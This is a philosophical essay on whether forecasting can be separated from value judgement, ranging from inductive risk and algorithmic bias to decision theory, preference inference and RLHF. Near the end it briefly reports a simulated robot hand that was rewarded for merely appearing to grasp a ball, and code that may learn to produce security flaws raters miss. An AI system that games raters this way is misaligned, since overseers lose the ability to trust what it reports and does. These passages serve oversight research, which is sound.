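In *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) divide decision-making into prediction, which assigns probabilities to outcomes, and judgement, which assigns values to their consequences. Machine learning, in which a computer program finds patterns in past examples and applies them to new cases, makes prediction inexpensive. Their *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (2019) gives the example of a bank deciding whether to approve a card payment. The bank would approve the payment if it were certain it was genuine and refuse it if it were certain of fraud. When it is unsure, it also needs to know how bad it is to turn away an honest customer and how bad it is to pay a thief, and a better fraud detector does not provide that information.

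Similarly, a program that reads medical scans might report a 66.6% chance that a mass in a patient's liver is benign, a 33.3% chance that it is malignant and a 0.1% chance that it isn't real. Before ordering an invasive examination, somebody has to judge how good or bad it would be, in each of these cases, to examine the patient or to leave them alone.

The strongest version of the claim is that prediction and value judgement never overlap. A forecaster could then work without knowing what anyone wants, people with opposed values could use the same forecast, and better forecasting would not settle what they ought to want.

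The economists use "judgement" to cover more than value judgements, though. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018), in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, model it as noticing a hidden opportunity or a hidden cost that changes what an action is worth. A hidden cost may be a fact, such as a weak riverbank that would make the barrier more expensive. Some of what they call judgement is therefore forecasting, just as Ana's loss of 100 could include a forecast of the damage.

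### The probability at which to act

Suppose someone is deciding whether to take a precaution. Let c be the cost of taking it needlessly, b the net benefit of taking it when it turns out to be needed, and p the probability that it will be needed. Compared with doing nothing, the precaution gains b with probability p and loses c with probability 1 − p. It is worth taking when

p × b > (1 − p) × c

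Moving the terms in p to one side gives p × (c + b) > c, so one should act when p is above the threshold

p* = c / (c + b)

Ana's threshold of 0.3 fits this formula. A needless barrier costs her 30. A barrier that stops a flood also costs 30 but saves her 100, a net benefit of 70. The threshold is therefore 30/(30 + 70) = 0.3, regardless of the probability of a flood.

Suppose the hydrologist announces a 0.3 chance that the river will flood tonight. A care home by the river loses 1 if it moves its residents needlessly and gains 9 if it moves them ahead of a flood, so its threshold for moving them is a 0.1 chance of flooding. A man who has parked his old van nearby also loses 1 if he moves it needlessly, but he gains only 1 if the river floods, so his threshold is 0.5. Both accept the forecast, but the care home should evacuate, with an expected gain of (0.3 × 9) − (0.7 × 1) = 2, while the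 man should leave the van, because moving it has an expected loss of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

The hydrologist could give a probability without knowing about the man with the van or the residents. If she had issued a warning instead, she would have had to pick a cut-off probability for issuing it. With a cut-off of 0.1, she would have issued the warning and the man would have gone out to move his van, but with a cut-off of 0.5, she would have issued no warning and the residents would have stayed in bed.

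### Rudner's argument from inductive risk

The philosopher Richard Rudner thought that scientists cannot avoid picking cut-offs. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), he began by rejecting some weaker arguments for the same conclusion. Values obviously affect which problems scientists study, but a defender of value-free science can reply that this choice comes before the science starts. Scientists also have biases, but a perfect scientist wouldn't let them affect her work. Rudner wanted an argument that would apply even to a perfect scientist, and it runs like this:

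1. Scientists, as part of their job, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. To accept a hypothesis, a scientist therefore has to decide that the evidence for it is strong enough.
4. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad, ethically, a mistake would be.
5. So scientists make value judgements as part of their job.

The philosopher Carl Hempel coined the term inductive risk for the danger of such mistakes. Rudner's own examples were a drug that might contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient and a batch of belt buckles that might be defective. Under the threshold formula, if shipping a toxic batch of the drug is 999 times as bad as throwing away a safe one, the company should discard any batch with more than a 0.1% chance of being toxic. If shipping defective buckles is only 4 times as bad as scrapping good ones, the company can tolerate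 up to a 20% chance that a batch is defective.

Ordinary statistics involves the same decision. Researchers usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. Rudner quoted a textbook that gave 5%, 1% and 0.3% as the common levels and said there was "nothing sacred" about them. A researcher who switches from 5% to 1% will raise fewer false alarms but miss more real effects, and she can't tell from her data which mistake is worse. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they had settled for that probability and not a higher one.

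He concludes that only the decision to treat the question as settled depends on what is at stake. This doesn't imply that a drug's toxicity depends on anyone's values, or that scientists may believe whatever suits them.

### Jeffrey's reply

Richard Jeffrey, a philosopher of probability and decision-making, rejected the premise that scientists accept hypotheses. His paper *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) is the classic source of the view that scientists should only assign probabilities to hypotheses in the light of the evidence. In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, Johnson sets out this view.

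Jeffrey argued that nobody can say how bad a mistake would be without knowing what people will do with the hypothesis. Winsberg (2024), in *Managing Values in Science*, gives the example of a faulty buckle. If someone trusts it in a classroom, his trousers fall down, but if he trusts it on a mountain, he may fall to his death. No single threshold for accepting that the buckle is sound would suit both situations, but a probability would suit everybody because each person could decide whether it was high enough for their purposes.

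Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.3 has still accepted a hypothesis, namely that the probability is 0.3. She could be wrong about that too, so she has to decide whether her evidence is good enough, and that again depends on how bad a mistake would be.

Jeffrey thought this was a confusion. Being 30% confident of a flood is a state of mind, and it doesn't require a further decision to accept a claim about one's confidence. Critics answer that scientists don't have exact probabilities in their heads, so they have to settle on a number. Jeffrey conceded that settling on one without using values presents "great practical difficulties", because no agreed logic fixes the right probability for a given body of evidence.

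But even if publishing a number is a decision, the number itself need not depend on the stakes. Suppose the hydrologist thinks the chance of a flood is 0.08 but reports 0.12 because she is worried about the care home. The managers have already allowed for the danger to the residents by setting a low threshold of 0.1. They will now evacuate when they shouldn't by their own values, because she has counted the residents' safety a second time. Her values can properly affect how long she spends checking the estimate, since a mistake could kill people, but once she has checked it, she serves everyone best by reporting what she believes.

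### Choices that come before the probability

Heather Douglas, who revived Rudner's argument in the 2000s, applied it to earlier stages of research. In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, she describes a study completed in 1978 in which researchers gave three groups of rats different doses of dioxin, a toxic chemical, and kept a fourth group for comparison. After two years they killed the rats and examined slides of their livers for tumours. Over the next fourteen years, three other teams examined the same slides and came to different conclusions about how many rats had liver cancer.

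If a scientist counts the doubtful slides as cancerous, dioxin looks more dangerous, which may lead to needless regulation. Counting them as healthy makes it look safer, and an industry-sponsored review of the slides helped to weaken water standards in Maine. Douglas argues that scientists have to weigh such consequences when the evidence leaves them unsure, as other people do. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, and courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent.

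A follower of Jeffrey would tell the scientist to record her doubt about each slide and carry it through to the final probability. Douglas replies that this is often impossible in practice. For example, studies of causes of death often rely on death certificates, which are especially unreliable for rare cancers such as soft-tissue sarcoma. Nobody knows the error rate well, and other records are expensive or hard to find, so the researchers have no precise figure to use. Douglas adds Rudner's point that an estimate of uncertainty is itself uncertain.

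The practical objection seems stronger to me than the regress, because it holds even if everything Jeffrey said about states of mind is true.

Douglas argues that even reporting raw data can involve value judgements, because somebody has to decide what to record as a tumour. But if each person who examines the slides publishes a separate count, anyone can work out how dangerous dioxin looks under a strict rule for identifying tumours and under a lenient one. The value judgement is then in the choice of rule, which other people can see. Scientists can't do this for every choice in a study, because there are too many choices and some go unnoticed. Douglas distinguishes values from evidence and accepts that no "is" entails an "ought".

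### Claiming less

The philosopher Gregor Betz defends value-free science by advising scientists to hedge. *Science and Values*, by Ratti and Russo, reports that he thinks they can avoid value-laden decisions by making "uncertainty explicit and articulating findings carefully". A hydrologist who can't defend a figure of 0.3 may still be able to say that the chance of a flood is between 0.2 and 0.4. If the evidence for this weaker statement is overwhelming, people will accept it however much they mind a mistake. Rudner could insist that a value judgement still sets the standard for accepting it, but no realistic difference in values would change whether people accept it.

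This works as long as the hedged statement is still useful. A range of 0.2 to 0.4 is as good as an exact figure for the care home, because all of it is above 0.1. If the hydrologist has to widen the range to 0.05 to 0.4 to be safe, the man with the van can still use it, because all of it is below 0.5, but the care home can't. She could then give the managers her best guess and risk being wrong, or say nothing and leave them to guess, though they know much less about rivers. Which is better depends partly on how each kind of mistake would affect the residents.

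Advisers also don't always choose the form of their answer. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers, partly because of how they have to communicate their results. If the council insists on a scale of green, amber and red, a hydrologist who is torn between amber and red has to pick one, and she can't choose sensibly without considering what people will do in response.

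Rudner is therefore right about scientists who have to give a verdict, and Jeffrey is right about those who can give a well-founded probability instead. Much scientific advice falls between these cases. Scientists can reduce the influence of their own values by publishing probabilities, ranges and raw records, but they will rarely remove it completely. Replacing their values with the public's is also difficult, and Winsberg doubts that anyone could give scientists a usable list of values.

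### Words that describe and evaluate

The hypotheses discussed so far have been factual, even when the decision to accept them depended on a value judgement. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that many ordinary statements can't be sorted neatly into facts and value judgements. His example in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002) was the word "cruel". A parent who calls a teacher cruel is criticising him, while a historian who writes that a king's cruelty provoked a rebellion is explaining an event. Philosophers call such words thick, and they call words such as "good" and "wrong" thin because they evaluate things but barely describe them.

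Putnam argued that facts and values are entangled, so that a historian who gave up all evaluative words would be less able to describe what happened. He still thought the two were different, and in a passage that Winsberg quotes, he complains that people often mishear him as denying the difference.

The standard reply, associated with the British philosopher R. M. Hare, is that we can separate a thick word's description from its evaluation. On this view, to call an act cruel is to say that it deliberately causes suffering, and also to condemn it. But a boxer deliberately causes suffering and needn't be cruel. If we add that the suffering must be needless, somebody has to judge what is needed, which is itself an evaluation. John McDowell argued that there may be no neutral description of what all cruel acts have in common. If so, someone who couldn't see the point of condemning cruelty wouldn't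 know how to apply the word to new cases.

Even if McDowell is right about that, people who agree on the facts of cruelty may still want different things. Two councillors can agree that a prison regime is cruel while one wants to abolish it and the other thinks the deterrence justifies it. A forecaster can also break the question down for a particular purpose, by predicting how many hours prisoners will spend alone and how many prisoners will injure themselves. The councillors can check these predictions without first agreeing on whether to call the regime cruel. The predictions probably won't capture everything they meant by the word, so the separation of prediction from value judgement is useful but incomplete.

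A program could even learn to apply "cruel" from thousands of labelled examples, without a definition. It would then be predicting what the people who labelled the examples would call cruel, and its data would include their evaluations.

### Choosing what to predict

The best-known case of a badly chosen target comes from American health care. In *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a program that helped hospitals choose patients for extra care. The program was meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but need is hard to measure, so the developers trained it to predict what each patient's care would cost.

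The program predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. At the score that automatically qualified someone for the extra care, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing this disparity would raise the share of qualifying patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. They then worked with the program's manufacturer on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients, compared with white patients with the same score, by 84%.

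Part of the developers' mistake was factual. They used cost as a measurable proxy for need, but cost tracked need less well in one group than in the other. Medical records could reveal this, but not that extra care should go to the sickest patients. An insurer that only wanted to cut its spending might have had good reason to keep predicting cost.

### Choosing how to penalise mistakes

Developers also have to choose a loss function, which sets the penalty for each mistake a program makes in training. Training adjusts the program to keep the average penalty low. A common choice is the squared error. If the program forecasts a flood with probability q, the penalty is (1 − q)² when a flood comes and q² when it doesn't. If the true probability is p, the expected penalty is

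p × (1 − q)² + (1 − p) × q²

This is smallest when q equals p, so the program does best by reporting the true probability, whatever a flood would cost anyone.

Suppose the developers have the care home in mind and multiply the penalty for missing a flood by nine. The expected penalty is now smallest when

q = 9p / (1 + 8p)

When the true chance of a flood is 0.1, the program reports 0.5, and when the true chance is 0.3, it reports 0.79. An alarm that goes off above 0.5 suits the care home, because it goes off whenever the true chance is above 0.1. But if the man with the van mistakes 0.79 for a probability, he will move the van even though the true chance, 0.3, is below his threshold. Developers can allow for the stakes in either the loss function or the threshold, but users need to know which the developers chose.

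The ordinary squared error isn't entirely neutral either, because all real programs make errors and different penalties weight those errors differently. If a flood follows a forecast of 0.01, the squared error is 0.98, only about a fifth more than the 0.81 for a forecast of 0.1. Another common penalty uses the logarithm of the forecast and is twice as large for 0.01 as for 0.1. A perfect forecaster does best under both penalties by reporting the true probability, but the two can rank flawed programs differently.

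The flaws that matter in a forecast depend on who is using it. The care home needs a program that can distinguish a chance of 0.05 from one of 0.15, but distinguishing 0.6 from 0.9 wouldn't help, because the home would evacuate in either case. More broadly, Bryan and Gans (2026), in *Training AI for When Humans Will Use It*, find that when people combine a program's predictions with their own checks and other information, training it for the greatest overall accuracy generally doesn't make it most valuable.

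### Johnson's argument about algorithms

Johnson argues that such choices make algorithms value-laden even in principle, and that an engineer with no biases or commercial pressures would still have to make them. Any finite set of data fits many different predictions about new cases, so a program needs assumptions that go beyond the data. Because its predictions can be wrong, someone also has to decide how much error to allow. A program that recognises people with 75% accuracy may be good enough to switch on office lights, but not to stop a car from hitting pedestrians.

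Johnson draws on the philosopher Helen Longino to argue that an engineer who chooses the assumptions by purely scientific standards, such as simplicity, still brings in values. In one of Johnson's examples, American regulators approved the sleeping drug Ambien in 1992 with the same recommended dose for men and women. Twenty years later, research showed that women had been getting nearly twice as much as they should. Researchers had treated male bodies as the standard case, which made the theory simpler.

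The example shows that a preference for simplicity can conceal a social assumption. But it is weaker evidence that scientific standards can't be separated from values, because the recommended dose was wrong by an ordinary scientific standard. Measuring how quickly women's bodies processed the drug was enough to show the error, though values may explain why nobody checked this sooner.

Johnson's main case is COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. American judges consult it when deciding on bail, sentencing and parole. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed more than seven thousand of its scores and reported that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Researchers then proved that several reasonable standards of fairness generally conflict. A made-up example with two groups of 100 defendants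 shows why.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested | 50 | 32 |
| Labelled high risk | 50, of whom 40 are rearrested | 20, of whom 16 are rearrested |
| Labelled low risk | 50, of whom 10 are rearrested | 80, of whom 16 are rearrested |
| Share of those not rearrested who had a high-risk label | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 68 (6%) |
| Share of those rearrested who had a low-risk label | 10 of 50 (20%) | 16 of 32 (50%) |

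In both groups, 80% of the people labelled high risk and 20% of those labelled low risk are rearrested, so the labels mean the same thing. But among people who would not be rearrested, those in group A are more than three times as likely to be labelled high risk as those in group B. Unless the groups have the same rate of rearrest or the program makes no mistakes, its developers can't make all of these rates equal across the groups at once. They can work out mathematically which combinations are possible, but somebody has to decide which kind of equality matters most.

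Rearrest is also a proxy. Courts want to know who will commit a crime, but the records show only whom the police arrest. If the police are more likely to arrest Black people than others for the same conduct, even a perfect prediction of rearrest will exaggerate how much the groups differ in offending.

A defender of COMPAS could borrow Jeffrey's reply and say that the program only supplies a risk score, which judges are free to interpret. Johnson answers that the scores do influence judges' rulings, and that most machine learning programs do more than give probabilities, because people use them to classify cases automatically. Rudner's argument applies fully to those programs, but it applies less to a program that only gives the probability of a clearly defined event. Two engineers with opposed politics could agree on which event to predict and how to score the predictions, and then test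 whose program does better. Their values would have influenced what they chose to test, but the result would not depend on what either of them wanted it to be.

### Predicting what people prefer

In their formal models, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb assumed that only people could supply judgement. *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, however, ends by suggesting that machines might learn to predict it. Whenever a person overrules a program because of a drawback it missed, her decision becomes another training example, and with enough examples the program may be able to predict the next decision. But the economists expected that rare events would provide too few examples, privacy would keep some data out of reach, and workers might sabotage the training if they thought the machine would replace them.

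Researchers have since made such predictions on a large scale. *A Foundation Model to Predict and Capture Human Cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, a language model trained on more than 10 million choices that over 60,000 people made in 160 psychological experiments. Centaur predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than existing psychological models did.

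A good enough model of this kind could show whether most residents would vote for the barrier, but not whether they would be right to. Researchers score such a model by comparing its predictions with people's choices. When people misjudge the odds in a gamble, a model that predicts their mistake scores higher than one that picks the better bet. Because a choice depends on beliefs as well as preferences, predicting it correctly doesn't by itself reveal what the person wants.

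Developers could instead train a model to predict how residents would vote after an afternoon with the hydrologist, or which decision they would be glad of in ten years. These are different facts about the same people, and they may point to different decisions about the barrier. Even if a model predicted all of these facts accurately, the council would still have to decide which prediction to follow.

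## Whether choices reveal beliefs and preferences separately

Suppose the council has a complete record of the flood insurance each resident has bought or turned down. The record doesn't show whether a resident insured because she thinks a flood is likely or because she would badly need the money if one came. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the American statistician Leonard Savage gave conditions under which choices seem to reveal both her beliefs and her preferences.

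### Savage's theorem

Savage described every option as an act, which has some outcome in each possible state of the world. Buying flood insurance is an act that brings a payout if the river floods and costs the premium if it doesn't. He imagined a person who could rank all possible acts, and he set out axioms for her ranking. If she prefers A to B and B to C, for example, she must prefer A to C. And if two acts have the same outcome in some state, her choice between them must not depend on what that outcome is.

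He proved that anyone who obeys all the axioms chooses as though she were maximising expected utility. According to *Context-dependent Utilities*, her ranking fixes a single probability function and a utility function that is unique except for its zero point and unit.

Roughly, the method uses a person's choices among gambles to infer first her probabilities and then her utilities. Suppose a resident, Fay, can choose between $100 if the river floods and $100 if a card drawn from a shuffled pack is a heart. If she prefers to bet on the heart, she seems to think that a flood is less likely than 1 in 4. Comparing the flood with other random draws narrows her probability down. If she is then indifferent between $100 for certain and a 50% chance of $250, $100 has half the utility of $250 for her, with the utility of no money set at zero.

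Inferring Fay's belief from her bet requires assuming that $100 is worth the same to her whether or not the river floods. If her kitchen is under water, she may need the money more. Decision theorists call this state-dependent utility.

### Two residents who make the same bets

Fay thinks the chance of a flood is 0.2, and a dollar is worth 1 unit of utility to her whether or not there is a flood. Her neighbour Gus thinks the chance is 0.1, but he has no savings for repairs, so a dollar is worth 2 units to him in a flood and 8/9 of a unit otherwise. For simplicity, neither of them values an extra dollar less as they get richer.

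| | Fay | Gus |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of flood × value of a dollar in a flood | 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 | 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 |
| Chance of no flood × value of a dollar otherwise | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 | 0.9 × 8/9 = 0.8 |

Expected utility depends only on these products. For example, a ticket that pays $50 in a flood and costs $10 otherwise is worth (0.2 × 50) − (0.8 × 10) = 2 to Fay and (0.1 × 2 × 50) − (0.9 × 8/9 × 10) = 2 to Gus. They will agree about every other bet on the river too, so we could not tell them apart by their bets alone.

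The same trick works for any number of states. Let p(s) be a person's probability for state s, and u(s, x) the utility she gets from outcome x in that state. Choose any other probabilities q(s), as long as none of them is zero, and change her utilities to

p(s) × u(s, x) / q(s)

When we multiply this by q(s) to get expected utility, q(s) cancels and leaves p(s) × u(s, x), as before. Fay's bets would also fit someone who is 90% sure of a flood and values a dollar at about 0.22 in a flood and 8 otherwise.

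Savage's method would assign a probability of 0.2 to both residents, because no other probability fits their bets if money is worth the same in every state. This is Fay's real probability, but it is twice Gus's. Gus still satisfies Savage's axiom that a preference between two fixed outcomes must stay the same in every state, because he prefers more money to less whether or not there is a flood. The axiom restricts the order in which he ranks outcomes, not how much more he cares about money in one state than in another.

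Betting in something with a stable value would solve the problem, but it is hard to know what has one. *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990), by Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane, shows this using bets on an exchange rate. In a simplified version, a dollar will buy either 100 or 200 yen next year, and a trader is indifferent between winning a dollar if the rate is 100 and winning a dollar if it is 200. If dollars have a constant value for her, she thinks the two rates equally likely. But her indifference also means that she values winning 100 yen at the first rate as much as winning 200 yen at the second. If yen have the constant value, she must think the rate of 100 twice as likely, which makes its probability 2/3. Both answers fit all her bets, and they differ only in which currency we treat as stable.

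### Asking people, and imagining other odds

The obvious remedy is to ask Gus how likely he thinks a flood is. He may not have a precise answer, or he may have a reason to exaggerate, so an economist might pay him to be accurate, for instance by fining him in proportion to the squared error of his forecast. That penalty encourages honesty only if money is worth the same to him in every state, and Gus minds a fine more in a flood. If he reports q, he expects to lose an amount proportional to

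(0.1 × 2) × (1 − q)² + (0.9 × 8/9) × q²

This is smallest when q is 0.2, so he will report 0.2 although he believes 0.1. Paying him for accuracy makes the forecast another bet, which reflects his preferences as well as his beliefs.

Karni and Schmeidler (1980), in *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, suggested asking people what they would choose if the probabilities were different. They wanted a theory to cover insurance for irreplaceable things such as life, health and heirlooms, where the value of money may well depend on what has happened. The economist Kenneth Arrow had claimed in 1974 that nobody could uniquely separate tastes from beliefs by observation in such cases. Karni and Schmeidler replied that this depended on what one assumed about behaviour.

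Fay and Gus show how the method works. Each would give up at most 25 cents in the dry state for a dollar in a flood, because 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. If they supposed that a flood was as likely as not, Fay would give up a dollar, but Gus would give up $2.25, because a dollar is worth 2 to him in a flood and only 8/9 otherwise. At even odds, their trading rates depend only on how much they value money in a flood relative to the dry state. Dividing each person's real rate by this hypothetical one gives the odds that person believes in. For Fay, 0.25/1 is odds of 1 to 4, a probability of 0.2. For Gus, 0.25/2.25 is odds of 1 to 9, a probability of 0.1.

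This calculation works only if Gus values money in the imagined case as he does in the real one. Karni and Schmeidler therefore added a consistency axiom that ties the imagined choices to the real ones. They proved that with this axiom the probabilities are unique, provided that in every state the person cares which outcome he gets.

Some of the choices they needed are very strange. Their football fan has to compare watching a match in the stadium when it rains with watching it at home when the sun is shining, although nobody can choose the weather. They admitted that "it is hard to imagine an actual situation involving this kind of choice". In their defence, people do sometimes choose between probabilities. A traveller who cancels a flight in bad weather and goes by land changes her own chance of dying, and so reveals something about how she values being alive.

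In a 1983 version with Karl Vind, Karni and Schmeidler required people only to rank acts under one stipulated set of probabilities, as Fay and Gus did. That is much easier to imagine, but Gus still has to answer as if he accepted odds he thinks are wrong, and no real choice can confirm that he did. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane's own remedy also uses hypothetical gambles, in which a random device picks both the state and the prize.

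In *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, Karni and Schmeidler instead accepted that many probabilities fit the same choices and gave an economic reason for selecting one of them. This may be enough for an economist who needs a consistent way to describe behaviour, but it won't help a hydrologist who wants to know what Gus expects.

In *Rejecting Representationalism*, the philosophers Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg doubt that preferences determine beliefs and utilities at all. They imagine that Sherlock Holmes acquires the beliefs and utilities of his enemy Moriarty but somehow keeps his own preferences. Savage's theorem would give the same description of him as before. It shows only that a possible expected utility maximiser would share Holmes's preferences, not that Holmes is one. *Realism and representations in decision theory* likewise distinguishes representations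 that yield the same preferences from representations that are psychologically equivalent.

Real people also don't seem to maximise expected utility. In one of Meacham and Weisberg's examples, someone drives across town to save $10 on $50 of groceries, but won't make the same trip to save $10 on a $2,295 computer. We could explain this by supposing that she especially loves bargains. But if we invent a new desire for every odd choice, utility becomes whatever is left of a preference after we take out the beliefs. Otherwise, we have to work out what mistakes she makes as well as what she believes and wants.

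### When the person may be irrational

Researchers in machine learning face this problem when they try to infer people's goals from their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who knows what a person would do in every situation and wants to split this behaviour into two parts. One is a reward function, which gives a number for how much the person wants each action in each situation. The other is a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the person's reasoning, mistakes and biases.

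Any reward function can fit any behaviour if the planner, the process that turns rewards into actions, is strange enough. The table gives four explanations for why Ana, the councillor, supports the flood barrier.

| What Ana wants | How she pursues it |
|---|---|
| To keep the town dry at a reasonable cost | Fairly well, with some biases |
| The exact opposite | Exactly backwards, so that she always does what would suit someone with the opposite goal |
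| To do precisely what she does at every moment | Perfectly |
| Nothing | She doesn't; she would act the same way whatever she wanted |

All four make the same predictions about everything Ana will ever do, so watching her for longer can't help tell them apart. The practical danger is large. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof that if an assistant knows nothing about a person's goal, then however it behaves, there is some goal it would serve at least half as badly as possible.

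When theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann found that this preference doesn't count against a backwards Ana. They measured an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could produce it.

Suppose we have a program that produces the true explanation of Ana. To get the opposite explanation, we only need to put a minus sign in front of her goal and another in the planner, which adds almost nothing to the program's length. To get the explanation in which Ana perfectly pursues whatever she does, we use the true explanation to find out what she would do, then give that action a reward of 1 and all others 0. This also takes only a few extra lines, and we can start from any explanation, including the shortest, so the result must be nearly as short as the shortest explanation possible.

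They also conjectured that the true explanation is considerably longer than these absurd ones, because it has to describe people's biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what people want would have to include how much of each price was a mistake. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, and can change their minds when they hear an argument. This is good evidence that the true explanation is complicated, but it doesn't prove that it is longer than the others. The result about the opposite goal doesn't depend on the conjecture.

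### The assumptions that fill the gap

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as reasonable behaviour. They call these normative assumptions, and the observer can't learn them from behaviour alone. People must already share many of them, since they constantly judge what others want and often agree.

We can rule out the backwards Ana with the weak assumption that people get what they want more often than they would by chance. But this doesn't rule out the Ana who wants everything she does, since she gets what she wants every time. To rule her out, we have to say which of Ana's actions are mistakes.

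Researchers commonly assume that people are noisily rational, meaning that they choose better options more often and make mistakes at random. This assumption leads to wrong conclusions when people keep making the same mistake. If someone forgets her umbrella every time it rains, a program that treats mistakes as random will infer that she likes getting wet.

In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a very strong hand. Only one pair of cards would let Bob beat her, but he has been betting confidently. Alice calls, so they compare hands. She may want the money and think, from the cards, that she will win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, from his confidence, that he has the better hand. Both combinations of belief and desire lead to the same call, so looking inside the person might help to tell them apart.

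If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half, while the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. But we would have to trust that a variable labelled "chance of winning" stands for that, and nobody has labelled the variables in a human brain. We could also watch Alice play when she knows what Bob holds, but to learn her goal from that we would have to assume that she acts sensibly on what she knows.

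### Objections to the result

The technical weak point is the measure of simplicity, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that one could design a language in which the true explanation is the shortest. They restrict their claims to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as adding a minus sign are short. This restriction seems fair, since a language designed to make the true explanation short would already contain that explanation.

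A deeper objection is that there is a fact about what Ana wants, however many formulas fit her behaviour. A commenter called Veedrac raised it in an exchange in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, comparing preferences with temperature. Some things really are hotter than others, even though we can assign larger numbers to either hotter or colder things and simplicity doesn't favour either choice. (Anders Celsius's original scale gave boiling water 0 and freezing water 100.) Veedrac thinks it is similarly a fact that he prefers a happy life to one of agony, and that anyone who denies this is mistaken about the world.

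The post replies that a preference is a stance we take towards a person, not a fact about her. Humans find it natural to take the same stance towards each other because evolution gave them the same capacity for empathy. An outside observer without that capacity could predict people perfectly and still conclude that they are fully rational, and according to the post it "would not be wrong."

This goes further than the theorem does. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour doesn't determine preferences, but something else might. Gus may have a definite opinion about whether the chance of a flood is 0.1 or 0.2, even though his bets don't determine which. Armstrong and Mindermann's comparison with Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" is loose, because what Ana wants is a fact about Ana, if it is a fact at all, and not a claim about what anyone ought to do.

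But Veedrac's objection doesn't solve the practical problem. An observer who hasn't felt agony can't check the analogy by introspection, and asking people doesn't settle it either, because what they say is also behaviour. A backwards Ana would also say that she wants the town to stay dry. Someone has to assume that people mostly mean what they say, and although that is a very safe assumption about humans, a programmer still has to put it in.

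### Ratings mix beliefs with values

Developers of AI systems make such assumptions when they train on people's ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare examples of a system's behaviour, and developers train the system to do more of what raters seem to like. But raters can respond only to what they think the system did. In an early experiment, raters watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. The raters rightly valued grasping, but they sometimes rewarded the hand for merely being in front of the ball because they mistook this for a grasp.

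Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose to correct for this by modelling what raters believe. They assume that a rater cares about certain features of the system's behaviour, and that her rating is a sum over those features:

rating = sum of (how much of the feature she thinks is there × how much she likes it)

The behaviour's real value to her is the same sum, calculated using the actual amount of each feature. If developers know what she believed about each example, they can infer her likes and dislikes from her ratings, then apply them to the facts.

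Lang and Forré illustrate this with a child who rates four stories. The features are rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons.

- Rule-breaking + moral lessons = −3
- Non-linear storytelling + moral lessons = 1
- Scariness + moral lessons = 0
- (3 × non-linear storytelling) + (2 × moral lessons) = 4

The second and fourth ratings give −1 for moral lessons and 2 for non-linear storytelling. The others then give −2 for rule-breaking and 1 for scariness. Four ratings are enough to predict how much the child will like any other story, as long as these are the only features she cares about and she noticed them correctly.

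In another example, a rater judges several pieces of computer code and doesn't notice that one has a security flaw. She sees no flaw in the others either, so her ratings give no evidence of how she feels about security flaws. Someone who hates flaws could give the same ratings as someone who loves them, so a system trained on these ratings might learn to produce flaws.

Having her also rate one piece of code with a flaw she notices solves this problem. Suppose she gives 5 to working code that she thinks is safe and −3 to working code with a flaw she has spotted. A flaw must then be worth −8 to her. Developers who know that she missed the flaw in the earlier piece can now correct its rating from 5 to −3, even though she still thinks that piece is safe.

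Ratings leave some ambiguity if two different sets of likes and dislikes would produce all the same ratings but give different real values to something the system could do. Lang and Forré prove that no ambiguity remains if every combination of features that can really occur is a weighted sum, with positive or negative weights, of the combinations that raters believed they saw. Ratings can therefore determine the real values even when raters are wrong about many examples, as long as developers know how the raters were wrong and the examples are varied enough.

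Assumptions about values can fill gaps too. If the child rates only three of the stories and none of them is scary, developers can still work out how much she likes scariness if they assume that children like scary stories exactly as much as they dislike moral lessons. If that assumption is false, their answer may be wrong, and they can't check the assumption using only the three ratings.

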